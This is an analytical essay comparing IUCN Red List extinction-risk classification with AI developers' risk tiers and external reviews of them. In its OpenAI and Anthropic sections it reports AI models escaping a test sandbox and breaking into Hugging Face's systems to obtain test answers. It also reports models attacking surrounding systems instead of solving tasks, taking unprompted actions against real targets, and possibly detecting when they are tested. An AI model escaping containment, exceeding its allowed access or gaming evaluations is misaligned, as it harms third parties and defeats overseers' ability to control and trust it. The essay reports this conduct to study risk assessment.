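Akçakaya and colleagues include this paper among recent critiques that raise new issues but also repeat old misconceptions. The main difficulty is what range size is supposed to measure. IUCN deliberately includes unsuitable land in a species' extent of occurrence because the figure measures how widely the risk is spread. A bird with two forest patches 200 kilometres apart is less likely to lose both to one fire than if the patches were next to each other, even if the area of forest is the same. A small range also isn't enough on its own to meet criterion B.

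The maps are still useful, and since 2014 IUCN's guidelines have let assessors use habitat maps to set an upper limit on a species' range. The 210 birds are best treated as species to check again, because satellite data alone can't show that each one meets the full criterion.

The criteria could easily be changed to catch more species, but Akçakaya and colleagues warn that a version sure to include every species at risk might also include many with negligible risk. Anyone who proposes a change therefore has to count both the at-risk species it would miss and the negligible-risk species it would include.

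### Why outcomes can't settle the argument

Waiting to see whether a prediction comes true can be a poor test if people act to prevent the outcome. When assessors list a species as Critically Endangered, conservationists may respond with captive breeding, hunting bans or new reserves. If the species then survives, a correct listing can look like a false alarm.

Suppose 100 species each have a 50% chance of extinction, and conservationists save 30 of the 50 that would have died out. An observer sees 20 extinctions and concludes that the assessors overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. Real conservation work may distort the record even more. Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated that, without conservation, birds and mammals would have gone extinct about three to four times as fast since 1993. The effect is clearly large, though the figure is uncertain because it rests on experts'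 judgements of what would have happened.

In 2021, IUCN moved the Atlantic bluefin tuna from Endangered to Least Concern. The change could mean that the old category had been too high, or that the stricter catch quotas governments had introduced in the meantime had worked.

Outcomes are more useful for finding species that assessors placed too low. If many species listed as Least Concern went extinct within a few decades, conservation efforts couldn't account for it, so something would be wrong with the criteria or how people applied them.

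### Tests on past and simulated extinctions

Researchers can avoid the problem by using species that nobody had listed when they declined. David Keith and colleagues did this in 2004 with pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving. Assessors applied the Red List criteria to evidence from before the extinction. They placed the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones, although Akçakaya and colleagues acknowledge that results varied widely because assessors interpreted the same evidence differently. The survivors were an important part of the test because an assessor who called everything Critically Endangered would have got a perfect score on extinct species alone.

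Jessica Stanton (2014) applied the criteria to the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that numbered in the billions before hunters and loggers destroyed its flocks. She found that it would have qualified as threatened long before it vanished from the wild around the end of the nineteenth century. A species can therefore be in danger even while it is numerous. If there were three billion birds, the population had to fall by 99.9997% to reach the 10,000 limit in criterion C, so only a criterion based on the rate of decline could have given a useful warning.

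Simulations let researchers observe many extinctions without anyone intervening. Keith and colleagues (2014) modelled a small Australian frog under climate change. They chose a short-lived species because critics doubted that a ten-year window could detect a threat as slow as climate change. The frog qualified as threatened 40 to 80 years before its predicted extinction, depending on what data the assessor had.

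Stanton and colleagues (2015) ran 100-year simulations of amphibians and reptiles with small ranges in the United States. They gave each population a Red List category at regular intervals, then measured how long it had been listed as threatened before it died out. When they used all the criteria, the median warning was 62 years, and 99% of the populations that went extinct had more than 20 years' warning. But half of those populations died out within 20 years of becoming Critically Endangered, so a government that waited for that category would often have acted late. The warnings were much shorter when only one criterion was available.

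These results are reassuring about species placed too low, at least for the kinds of animal and threat in the models. They are less informative about species placed too high, because warning times describe only populations that died out and don't show how many surviving populations had the same label.

Akçakaya and colleagues also cite high agreement with other systems for rating extinction risk, though they don't call it conclusive. Two systems that rely on similar evidence can share the same mistakes. Akçakaya and colleagues add that hundreds of experts helped develop the criteria and that population theory supports them. Those are good reasons to expect the criteria to work, but they aren't tests of whether the criteria do work.

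### How noisy counts cause both errors

Brendan Connors and colleagues studied both kinds of error in *The false classification of extinction risk in noisy environments* (2014). They simulated stable and declining populations, added realistic fluctuations and counting errors, and checked how often the measured trend was misleading. With a 30% threshold and ten years of data, about 40% of stable populations appeared to have declined past the threshold, and about 60% of real declines went undetected. Both error rates fell with longer records and higher thresholds.

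A simpler example shows why this happens. A survey team counts a stable population twice, ten years apart, and each count is typically wrong by about 20%. The team has roughly a 10% chance of finding a false decline of 30% or more, and about a 1% chance of finding one of 50% or more. If the population has really fallen by 35%, the team has about a 40% chance of measuring a decline of less than 30%.

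The same criterion can therefore place some species too high and others too low, and critics on both sides can find real examples. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more moderate declines, whereas better data help reduce both kinds of error. Since 2011, IUCN's guidelines have let assessors fit a statistical model to a longer series of counts when a population fluctuates strongly, instead of relying on the first and last years. Akçakaya and colleagues also cite simulations in which classifications under criterion A were robust to high uncertainty. Connors's figures suggest that this robustness depends heavily on the length of the record.

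### OpenAI's tiers since 2025

AI developers could inflate their tiers by repeatedly placing models in the higher tier as a precaution. OpenAI has the longest recent record to examine. In June 2025, it said its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and it gave the first High rating a month later. The table covers selected releases.

| Date | Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
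|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Below High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | Below High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | High | Below High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
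| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

High ratings spread quickly from specialised products to ordinary ones. The High cyber rating applied to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and then to GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level of capability, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, High in two areas. In August, updated versions of two of them, Sol and Luna, with the same ratings, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday chat model.

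A tier that contains every new model no longer helps anyone choose between them. IUCN defends its thresholds partly on the grounds that each threatened category contains a useful share of species, and OpenAI's High tier for biology would fail that test. OpenAI already distinguishes between models within a tier when it sets safeguards. It gave Sol and Terra classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer, and said it adapted the family's safeguards to what each model can do.

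A crowded High tier doesn't by itself prove that models are being rated too high. If every new model really can do what the High threshold describes, they should all be rated High.

### Telling progress from inflation

If tiers rise because models are improving, scores on the same tests should rise too. Before OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity, scores on an internal set of hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. OpenAI still kept the later model below High, so it wasn't moving models up at the first sign of improvement.

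The move to Critical also followed a jump in test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the same tests.

| Area | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Breaking into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| Cybersecurity | Working out how programs function without their source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
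| Cybersecurity | Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Biology | Questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Predicting how well altered viral shells assemble (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology | Predicting the effects of changes to a protein (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Astra did far better than Sol in cybersecurity and only slightly better, if at all, on these biology tests. Its tier rose in cybersecurity and stayed the same in biology, as a reader would expect if the tier change reflected real progress. However, SecureBio, an outside group, found that Astra had improved at some longer biology tasks.

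OpenAI's own experts also tested whether Astra could attack a browser without help. They could supervise it for safety but not give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The in-house result is stronger evidence of what Astra can do, because failures elsewhere can't disprove an ability that one success has shown, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can do the same to many systems.

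The biology ratings look more like possible inflation. OpenAI first used High as a precaution in July 2025, and 14 months later it still treated Astra's High biology rating as precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the tier's four tests. OpenAI thinks two of the four may be saturated, and says laboratory studies of whether the model helps people could still change its conclusion.

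OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which could also inflate the result. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above the 80% threshold. But Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it attempted. If it had done as well on the 16 it refused, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. It also passed the other two tests without any adjustment, so the scoring rule probably didn't decide the tier. The larger doubt is whether a model that answers such questions well can help a novice in a laboratory.

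A developer can check whether it is placing models too high by recording how many of its precautionary ratings later prove correct. If it makes 20 such ratings and gives each a 20% chance of being correct, about four should be. If none are, its estimates were probably too high, because accurate estimates would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Twenty real cases would be less informative than this suggests, because successive models resemble one another. The check also works only if somebody finishes the tests. OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber rating within a month, but a rating that remains unresolved can't show whether the developer's estimate was reasonable.

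Old tests also need to stay in use for small models. OpenAI has retired two tests it used for High cyber capability because its best models had saturated them. Those tests may still distinguish small models that belong in High from those that don't.

### The Hugging Face incident

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the question is instead whether OpenAI placed a model too low. In its June preview, OpenAI rated Sol below Critical because the model had found flaws in two browsers but hadn't turned them into a complete attack by itself. The company warned that tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. In the July system card, OpenAI likewise reported that Sol couldn't carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish without help.

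The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July, two days after that card appeared. According to OpenAI (2026), the models involved were Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with their refusals weakened and without the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity.

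Sol's tier for cybersecurity was High. OpenAI's statement gives no tier for the prototype, which the company never planned to release and has since deactivated.

Sol may have deserved a Critical rating. A model is Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and the incident came close to that description. But OpenAI hasn't said which of the two models did what, so the prototype may have been responsible for the hardest steps. Someone would also have to decide whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened. In August, after the incident, OpenAI still described Sol as High.

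Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) adds to the doubt. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of the model, to find two unknown flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. That is more than Sol managed in the June tests. However, people directed the work, and the Critical threshold for such flaws requires a model to act on its own.

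The evidence is stronger that OpenAI attached the wrong duties to the High tier. Its framework requires safeguards before release for High models, but also during development for Critical models. The incident happened during development, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every internal run in which models used tools. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The new rule applies to some High models, so OpenAI has in practice accepted that safeguards during development need to start before a model reaches Critical.

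A model's abilities also don't determine whether it will misuse them. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable hacker and has the higher tier, yet it was less likely to cause such an incident on this test. OpenAI later cautioned that this result doesn't prove Astra is reliable in other settings, especially since a model may detect when it is being tested.

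### Using incidents as tests

The incident is useful evidence, but a single break-in can't show whether a threshold is in the right place. A better method would be to pair models as Keith paired species. Researchers could match each model that caused an incident with a similar model that had the same kind of access but caused none. They would give assessors only the test results from before the incident, with the models' names removed, and check whether the assessors placed the model that caused the incident in a higher tier.

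*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, provides a few cases to start with: it mentions security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With three pairs, though, an assessor who guessed would get all three right one time in eight. Five pairs would reduce that to one in 32.

Researchers would have difficulty matching models by access. Meta's model, which was still in development, reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its environment. A more dangerous model in a properly sealed environment might never cause an incident, and researchers would wrongly count it as a survivor.

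AI developers also face the problem that a correct warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If Astra causes no major attack, that may be because its safeguards worked, so it won't show that Critical was too high. But developers can copy a model and test it in isolation with and without its safeguards, whereas conservationists can't rerun the last 50 years to see what would have happened to a turtle without protection. OpenAI ran similar tests after the Hugging Face incident, and based on them it believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. An outside team could repeat those tests if OpenAI keeps the models involved and lets the team use them.

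## Getting different assessors to agree

An outside team that repeated a developer's tests might still choose a different tier. IUCN adopted numerical criteria partly to make listings more consistent, but conservation biologists have since found in tests that people who apply the same rules to the same species often choose different categories.

### Experiments on consistency

Regan, Burgman and colleagues ran the most direct test in *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols* (2005). They gave 18 assessors identical information about 13 species. The assessors had to turn it into the figures that three systems require: the Red List, the ranking system of the conservation network NatureServe, and a points system from Florida's wildlife commission.

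Under all three systems, several species were rated anywhere from low risk to high risk, depending on the assessor. Assessors agreed most often about the highest-risk category (50–70%), less often about the lowest (20–40%), and poorly about the categories in between. The Red List's line between threatened and not threatened falls in that middle range.

Exact thresholds can't prevent such disagreements, because assessors first have to work out which numbers to compare with the thresholds. Regan and colleagues advised caution about any assessment by a single person. They recommended peer review, consensus among several assessors, training manuals and formal methods for handling uncertainty. Their experiment covered only thirteen species. It also came before most of the revisions to IUCN's guidelines, so today's assessors may agree more often.

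A year earlier, O'Grady, Burgman and colleagues had tested whether the same three systems agree with one another, in *Correlations among Extinction Risks Assessed by Different Systems of Threatened Species Categorization*. One researcher prepared the data for all 55 species and populations, nearly all of them mammals and birds, so that differences between assessors wouldn't affect the result. Software applied the Red List and Florida rules, and two NatureServe experts applied NatureServe's rules by hand. Correlations between the systems' rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

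The systems' ratings matched most closely for the species in most danger. Of the 34 species that qualified as Critically Endangered under the Red List's rules, 32 were also in NatureServe's highest-risk rank. The main exception was the southern bluefin tuna, which was in the third of NatureServe's five ranks and was the least threatened of all 55 species in the Florida system. The tuna were still numerous but had declined quickly. Florida's system adds up points for many characteristics, so a large population can offset a steep decline.

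These correlations may overstate agreement, because well over half the sample was in the category where agreement is easiest. An earlier study of Australian plants found correlations between systems as low as 0.04. The three systems also agreed with one another better than with computer models of each species' chance of extinction, with which their correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37. The models are noisy too, so the low figures don't show that the systems were wrong.

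### Why assessors disagree

Assessors may disagree because they have different data, interpret a term differently, differ in their risk tolerance, or have an interest in the outcome. Regan's experiment removed the first cause by giving everyone the same information. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* (Hayward, Child and colleagues, 2015) collects real cases of the other three. It is a review, so it shows how disagreements arise but not how common they are.

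Many of their cases depend on the meaning of "wild". The Red List counts only wild animals, and many threatened mammals live behind fences. Under the 2014 guidelines, a population isn't wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive management, such as supplying most of its food or "regularly" adding captive-bred animals. A population can still count as wild if a fence keeps out introduced predators. But the guidelines gave no number for "regularly", and some Australian assessors ignored fenced populations similar to those that assessors in New Zealand and South Africa counted. For the mala, a small Australian wallaby, assessors counted animals that conservationists had moved to an island but left out fenced populations on the mainland, within the species' original range.

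Assessors with different risk tolerances can put the same species in different categories. South Africa's black wildebeest number about 25,000, but many may be hybrids with the blue wildebeest. An assessor who counts only the herds known to be pure gets fewer than 1,000 mature individuals and lists the species as Vulnerable, while one who includes most of the doubtful herds lists it as Least Concern.

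People with a stake in the outcome can push a species' category up or down. Ranchers who trade in antelope gain from looser rules about what counts as a species' natural range. Conservationists may be reluctant to move a species to a lower-risk category if they expect to lose funding.

In practice the causes are hard to separate. The bontebok, another South African antelope, could be Endangered or Least Concern, depending on whether assessors include fenced herds that may be intensively managed or partly hybrid. Assessors also disagree about whether its range is only the historical 10,406 km² or includes another 15,156 km² of similar habitat nearby. On size alone, the historical range is within the Red List's 20,000 km² limit for Vulnerable under criterion B1, but the larger range is not. Some assessors favour the larger range because it would encourage landowners to keep bontebok, which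 may be good conservation policy but isn't evidence of where the animal used to live.

### The Red List's remedies

IUCN's first remedy is more detailed guidelines. Under the 2001 rules, assessors were to count wild populations within the natural range and those that people had introduced elsewhere for the species' benefit. By 2010 the guidelines also covered "self-sustaining" populations that people had moved or reintroduced, and in 2014 IUCN added the ten-year test and a list of examples. Each version settled some disputes but introduced new terms that assessors had to interpret.

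Training and documentation also help assessors understand the rules. According to National Red List, a website for countries that compile their own lists, IUCN can send trainers to run workshops, usually lasting four days, for national assessors. Hayward and colleagues wanted to require assessors to complete an accredited online course first. IUCN (2013) also set standards for the documentation behind each listing, along with consistency checks. If two assessors still disagree, their written reasons let a reviewer see whether the dispute is about the number of antelope or the meaning of "wild".

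Independent review makes a listing less likely to depend on one person's judgment. If five assessors work independently and each has a 70% chance of choosing the right category, there is an 84% chance that at least three will be right. The benefit is smaller if they all misread the same term. *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction* (Keith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004), the study of extinct and surviving species, found that consensus and allowing for uncertainty improved assessors' performance.

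Anyone who still disagrees with a published listing can petition IUCN to change it. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. The petitioner takes the disagreement to the specialists responsible for the listing, who may agree to change it.
2. If they don't agree, the petitioner submits a formal petition to IUCN's Red List staff. It must argue from the criteria and the evidence. IUCN doesn't consider political or economic objections.
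3. Both sides put their case in writing.
4. IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee considers the two cases, with advice from outside experts if it needs it, and makes a ruling.
5. IUCN publishes the ruling and keeps or changes the category accordingly.

The same committee maintains the guidelines, so when a petition exposes an ambiguous term, the committee can clarify it for all later assessors. But petitions correct only the listings that somebody cares enough to challenge, so a mistake about a valuable fish, which a trade association may contest, is more likely to be corrected than a mistake about a snail.

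Apart from Keith's result on consensus, the support for these remedies comes more from reasoning than from measurement. IUCN could test its training by giving the four-day course to half of a group of new assessors, then asking the whole group to classify the same species.

Hayward and colleagues describe another check. When South African assessors couldn't agree which antelope herds to count, they did the assessment both with and without the doubtful herds. Assessors don't need to settle such a disagreement if the category stays the same. Otherwise, readers can see which decision the category depends on.

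### Developers as their own assessors

AI developers usually assess their own models, so the person who interprets an ambiguous word often works for the company that will sell the model. Companies also rely on different evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about identical models.

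Outside reviewers can check such judgments. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

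The weakest part of the case was a staff survey. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version of the review, sets out the problems:

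- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 45%.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out. A heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers.
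- Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given reassuring answers.
- Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never directly answered the question.
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

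METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It suggested easy fixes: more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a space for any percentage.

METR also found two gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

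METR understood that Anthropic would revise its report to mention the unanswered question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore dropped one significant objection and one minor one from its updated review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the main argument.

The arrangement gave METR useful access but limited independence. METR saw non-public material, including the survey questions, under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. The review was also slow. METR began in March and published in May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover.

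If METR had reported only its rating of "very low", it would have appeared to agree completely with Anthropic. Reviewers therefore need to give separate verdicts on the conclusion and the evidence for it.

### Anthropic's second Risk Report

In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company made the change because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Senior staff had disagreed over which of the two ratings to use. They had access to the same company's records, so much of the dispute was probably about how cautious to be.

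Anthropic's other correction came from new data. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked requests for help with biological weapons were off for outside contractors who rated or tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, it has raised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

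Several independent assessors could have read the February report, agreed on a rating of "very low" and all been wrong, because even Anthropic didn't know about the gap. METR's review couldn't have found it either, since METR examined only the section on automated research.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that Anthropic's August rating for automated research was low, but with less confidence than before. The evidence went beyond a staff survey. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. The company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic also considered whether AI had doubled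 its rate of progress, which partly addresses METR's point about acceleration without full automation. It judged that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders still have to trust the company's choice of problems and of the 85% mark.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The narrower test may be reasonable, but when a company both writes and applies a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improved the definition or just suited the company.

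As of August, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request an external review of the new report. Anthropic instead had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft against internal documents, code and messages. The review found the draft largely faithful, but also found that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported and that an informative incident should not have been removed entirely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The check was useful because the model could search records that few outsiders see, but the model isn't an independent judge because Anthropic trained it.

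AI developers receive some outside scrutiny, but they mostly choose who gets access. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, and SecureBio has published a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI.

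For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than checking one company's argument. Having the same assessor examine all four companies makes the results easier to compare, but readers still can't tell whether a second assessor would have agreed.

### How three companies classify strong hacking ability

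Assessors who agree completely about a model's abilities could still rate it differently if they use different companies' rules, most clearly when the model is strong at hacking.

| Company | How its scheme treats strong hacking ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical, and Critical for Astra | Cyberattacks meet OpenAI's five conditions for setting tiers |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | The company considers that such a model could pose severe risk without safeguards |
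| Anthropic | No threshold or separate rating, as of August 2026 | Cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, as thezvi understands the argument |

Anthropic's August report covers four dangers: misaligned models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. Thezvi accepts there is a case for leaving out cyberattacks but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does so outside its system of thresholds. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by the security blogger, the company kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it by invitation to organisations that protect important software. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights but more filters.

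OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers at first. The two companies took similar precautions, but only OpenAI's model had a cyber tier. A reader who counted each company's Critical models would find one at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no dangerous hacking models.

A shared test gives a better comparison. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times using models from more than one company, with live internet access and some or all of the usual safeguards off. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets without anyone telling it to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Those totals don't show which model was more likely to act this way, because that depends on how many runs each one had. They also measure conduct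 rather than ability.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of these incidents. A danger without its own threshold therefore still affected Anthropic's ratings under another heading.

### A test of agreement

Any AI scheme could run its own version of Regan's experiment. The organisers would give several assessors the same evidence files, with model and company names removed, and the assessors would choose tiers without discussing them. The organisers would also ask for extra information to find out why the assessors disagreed.

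| Possible cause of disagreement | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|
| Different data | Give everyone the same file, and ask what important evidence is missing |
| Different readings of a term | Ask each assessor to write down the definitions they used |
| Different attitudes to risk | Ask for the probability that each tier is correct, as well as a choice |
| Interest in the outcome | Include an assessor from the developer and compare their choices with the outsiders' |

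In a hypothetical trial, five assessors classify six models using the earlier criterion for new flaws, which requires one serious flaw for the middle tier and ten across at least five programs for the top tier. Five assessors form ten pairs, so there can be up to ten pairwise agreements on each model.

| Model | Below both tiers | Middle | Top | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
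| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The assessors agreed in 40 of 60 pairs, or 67%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Of the 30 choices, 11 were below both tiers, 8 were middle and 11 were top. If the assessors had chosen at random in those proportions, two of them would have agreed (11/30)² + (8/30)² + (11/30)² of the time, or 34%. A standard measure called Fleiss's kappa removes this chance agreement:

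(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.67 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The assessors' notes show why they disagreed. Model C found one flaw, which let an attacker crash a program but not control it, and two assessors didn't count it as serious. Model D found eight flaws. The assessors gave similar probabilities that it could find ten with better tools, but only two chose the top tier as a precaution.

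The organisers then change the rules in two stages. First they define a serious flaw to include crashes, and all five assessors put model C in the middle tier. Agreement rises to 77% and the score to 0.65. Next they require assessors to choose the top tier whenever they think there is at least a 10% chance that a model belongs there. Four assessors now put model D in the top tier, while the fifth thinks the probability is only 5%. Agreement rises to 80% and the score to 0.69. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the evidence itself, so a better test could reduce it but a better definition couldn't. In a real trial, the organisers should use new assessors at each stage, because people may remember their earlier answers.

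Six models are too few to show whether the developer's assessor favours lower tiers. Suppose that in a longer trial the assessor disagrees with the outsiders' majority on eight models and chooses the lower tier for seven of them. If the assessor were equally likely to differ in either direction, seven or more lower tiers would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The cause might still be innocent, since someone who works with a model every day may know about weaknesses that aren't in the file. The organisers could check by asking the assessor to add the missing evidence and then giving everyone the updated file.

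Assessors can agree on every file and still be wrong if they all miss the same gap, as readers of Anthropic's February report could have. The trial should therefore include some models whose abilities later became clear, and give assessors only the earlier evidence. Developers should also agree, before they know the results, to give up any right to veto publication. Otherwise, the public might see only the trials in which the outsiders agreed with the company.

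## Revising the scheme without losing comparability

Two assessors who interpret a rule the same way can still reach different results if the rule changes between their assessments. IUCN limits this problem by dividing the Red List's rules between two documents. The standard contains the categories, the five criteria and their thresholds. The guidelines explain how to apply them, with definitions, formulas and examples. IUCN has not changed the standard since 2001 but has updated the guidelines 16 times.

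Akçakaya and colleagues explain that this stability is deliberate. A new threshold could make old and new assessments impossible to compare. It would also affect every national, regional and local system that uses or adapts the Red List's criteria.

### What IUCN settles in the guidelines

For example, the standard left open the size of the map squares used to measure a species' area of occupancy, although that size can decide the species' category. In 2003, IUCN specified two-kilometre squares in the guidelines, without having to change the thresholds.

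The extent of occurrence had a similar problem, because the standard let assessors leave out large gaps in a species' range. Suppose a bird lives in two rectangular forests, each 40 km wide and 50 km long, with 200 km of sea between their long sides. If assessors leave out the sea, the bird's extent of occurrence is 4,000 km², within the limit for Endangered under criterion B1, but if they include it, the figure rises to 14,000 km², within the limit for Vulnerable. Since 2006 the guidelines have called for a single outline around the whole range, and they now discourage leaving out gaps.

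IUCN has also used the guidelines to account for climate change. Criterion A3 covers future declines, but the standard doesn't explain how to predict them. IUCN added methods based on climate models to the guidelines in 2010 and extended those methods in 2024. Assessors still compare the predicted decline with the thresholds from 2001.

One drawback is that the ambiguous wording stays in the standard, where people continue to misread it. In *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments* (2022), Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues reported "considerable confusion" among researchers about the extent of occurrence, despite several attempts to clarify it. IUCN is now working on a quicker procedure for small changes to the standard, which it could use to align the standard's definitions of range with the guidelines. Another possible change is to count species that are Extinct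 in the Wild as threatened, which would immediately raise the number of threatened species without any change in nature.

Changes to the guidelines can affect comparability too. IUCN used to list some species as Near Threatened because they depended on conservation. When it ended this practice by changing the guidelines, some of those species could move to Least Concern without becoming any safer. Whether a change can move a species to a different category is therefore a better test of its effect on comparability than which document contains it.

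### Six conditions for a major change

IUCN can still make major changes to the standard, such as adding a criterion or moving a threshold. Akçakaya and colleagues list six conditions that they would expect such a proposal to meet:

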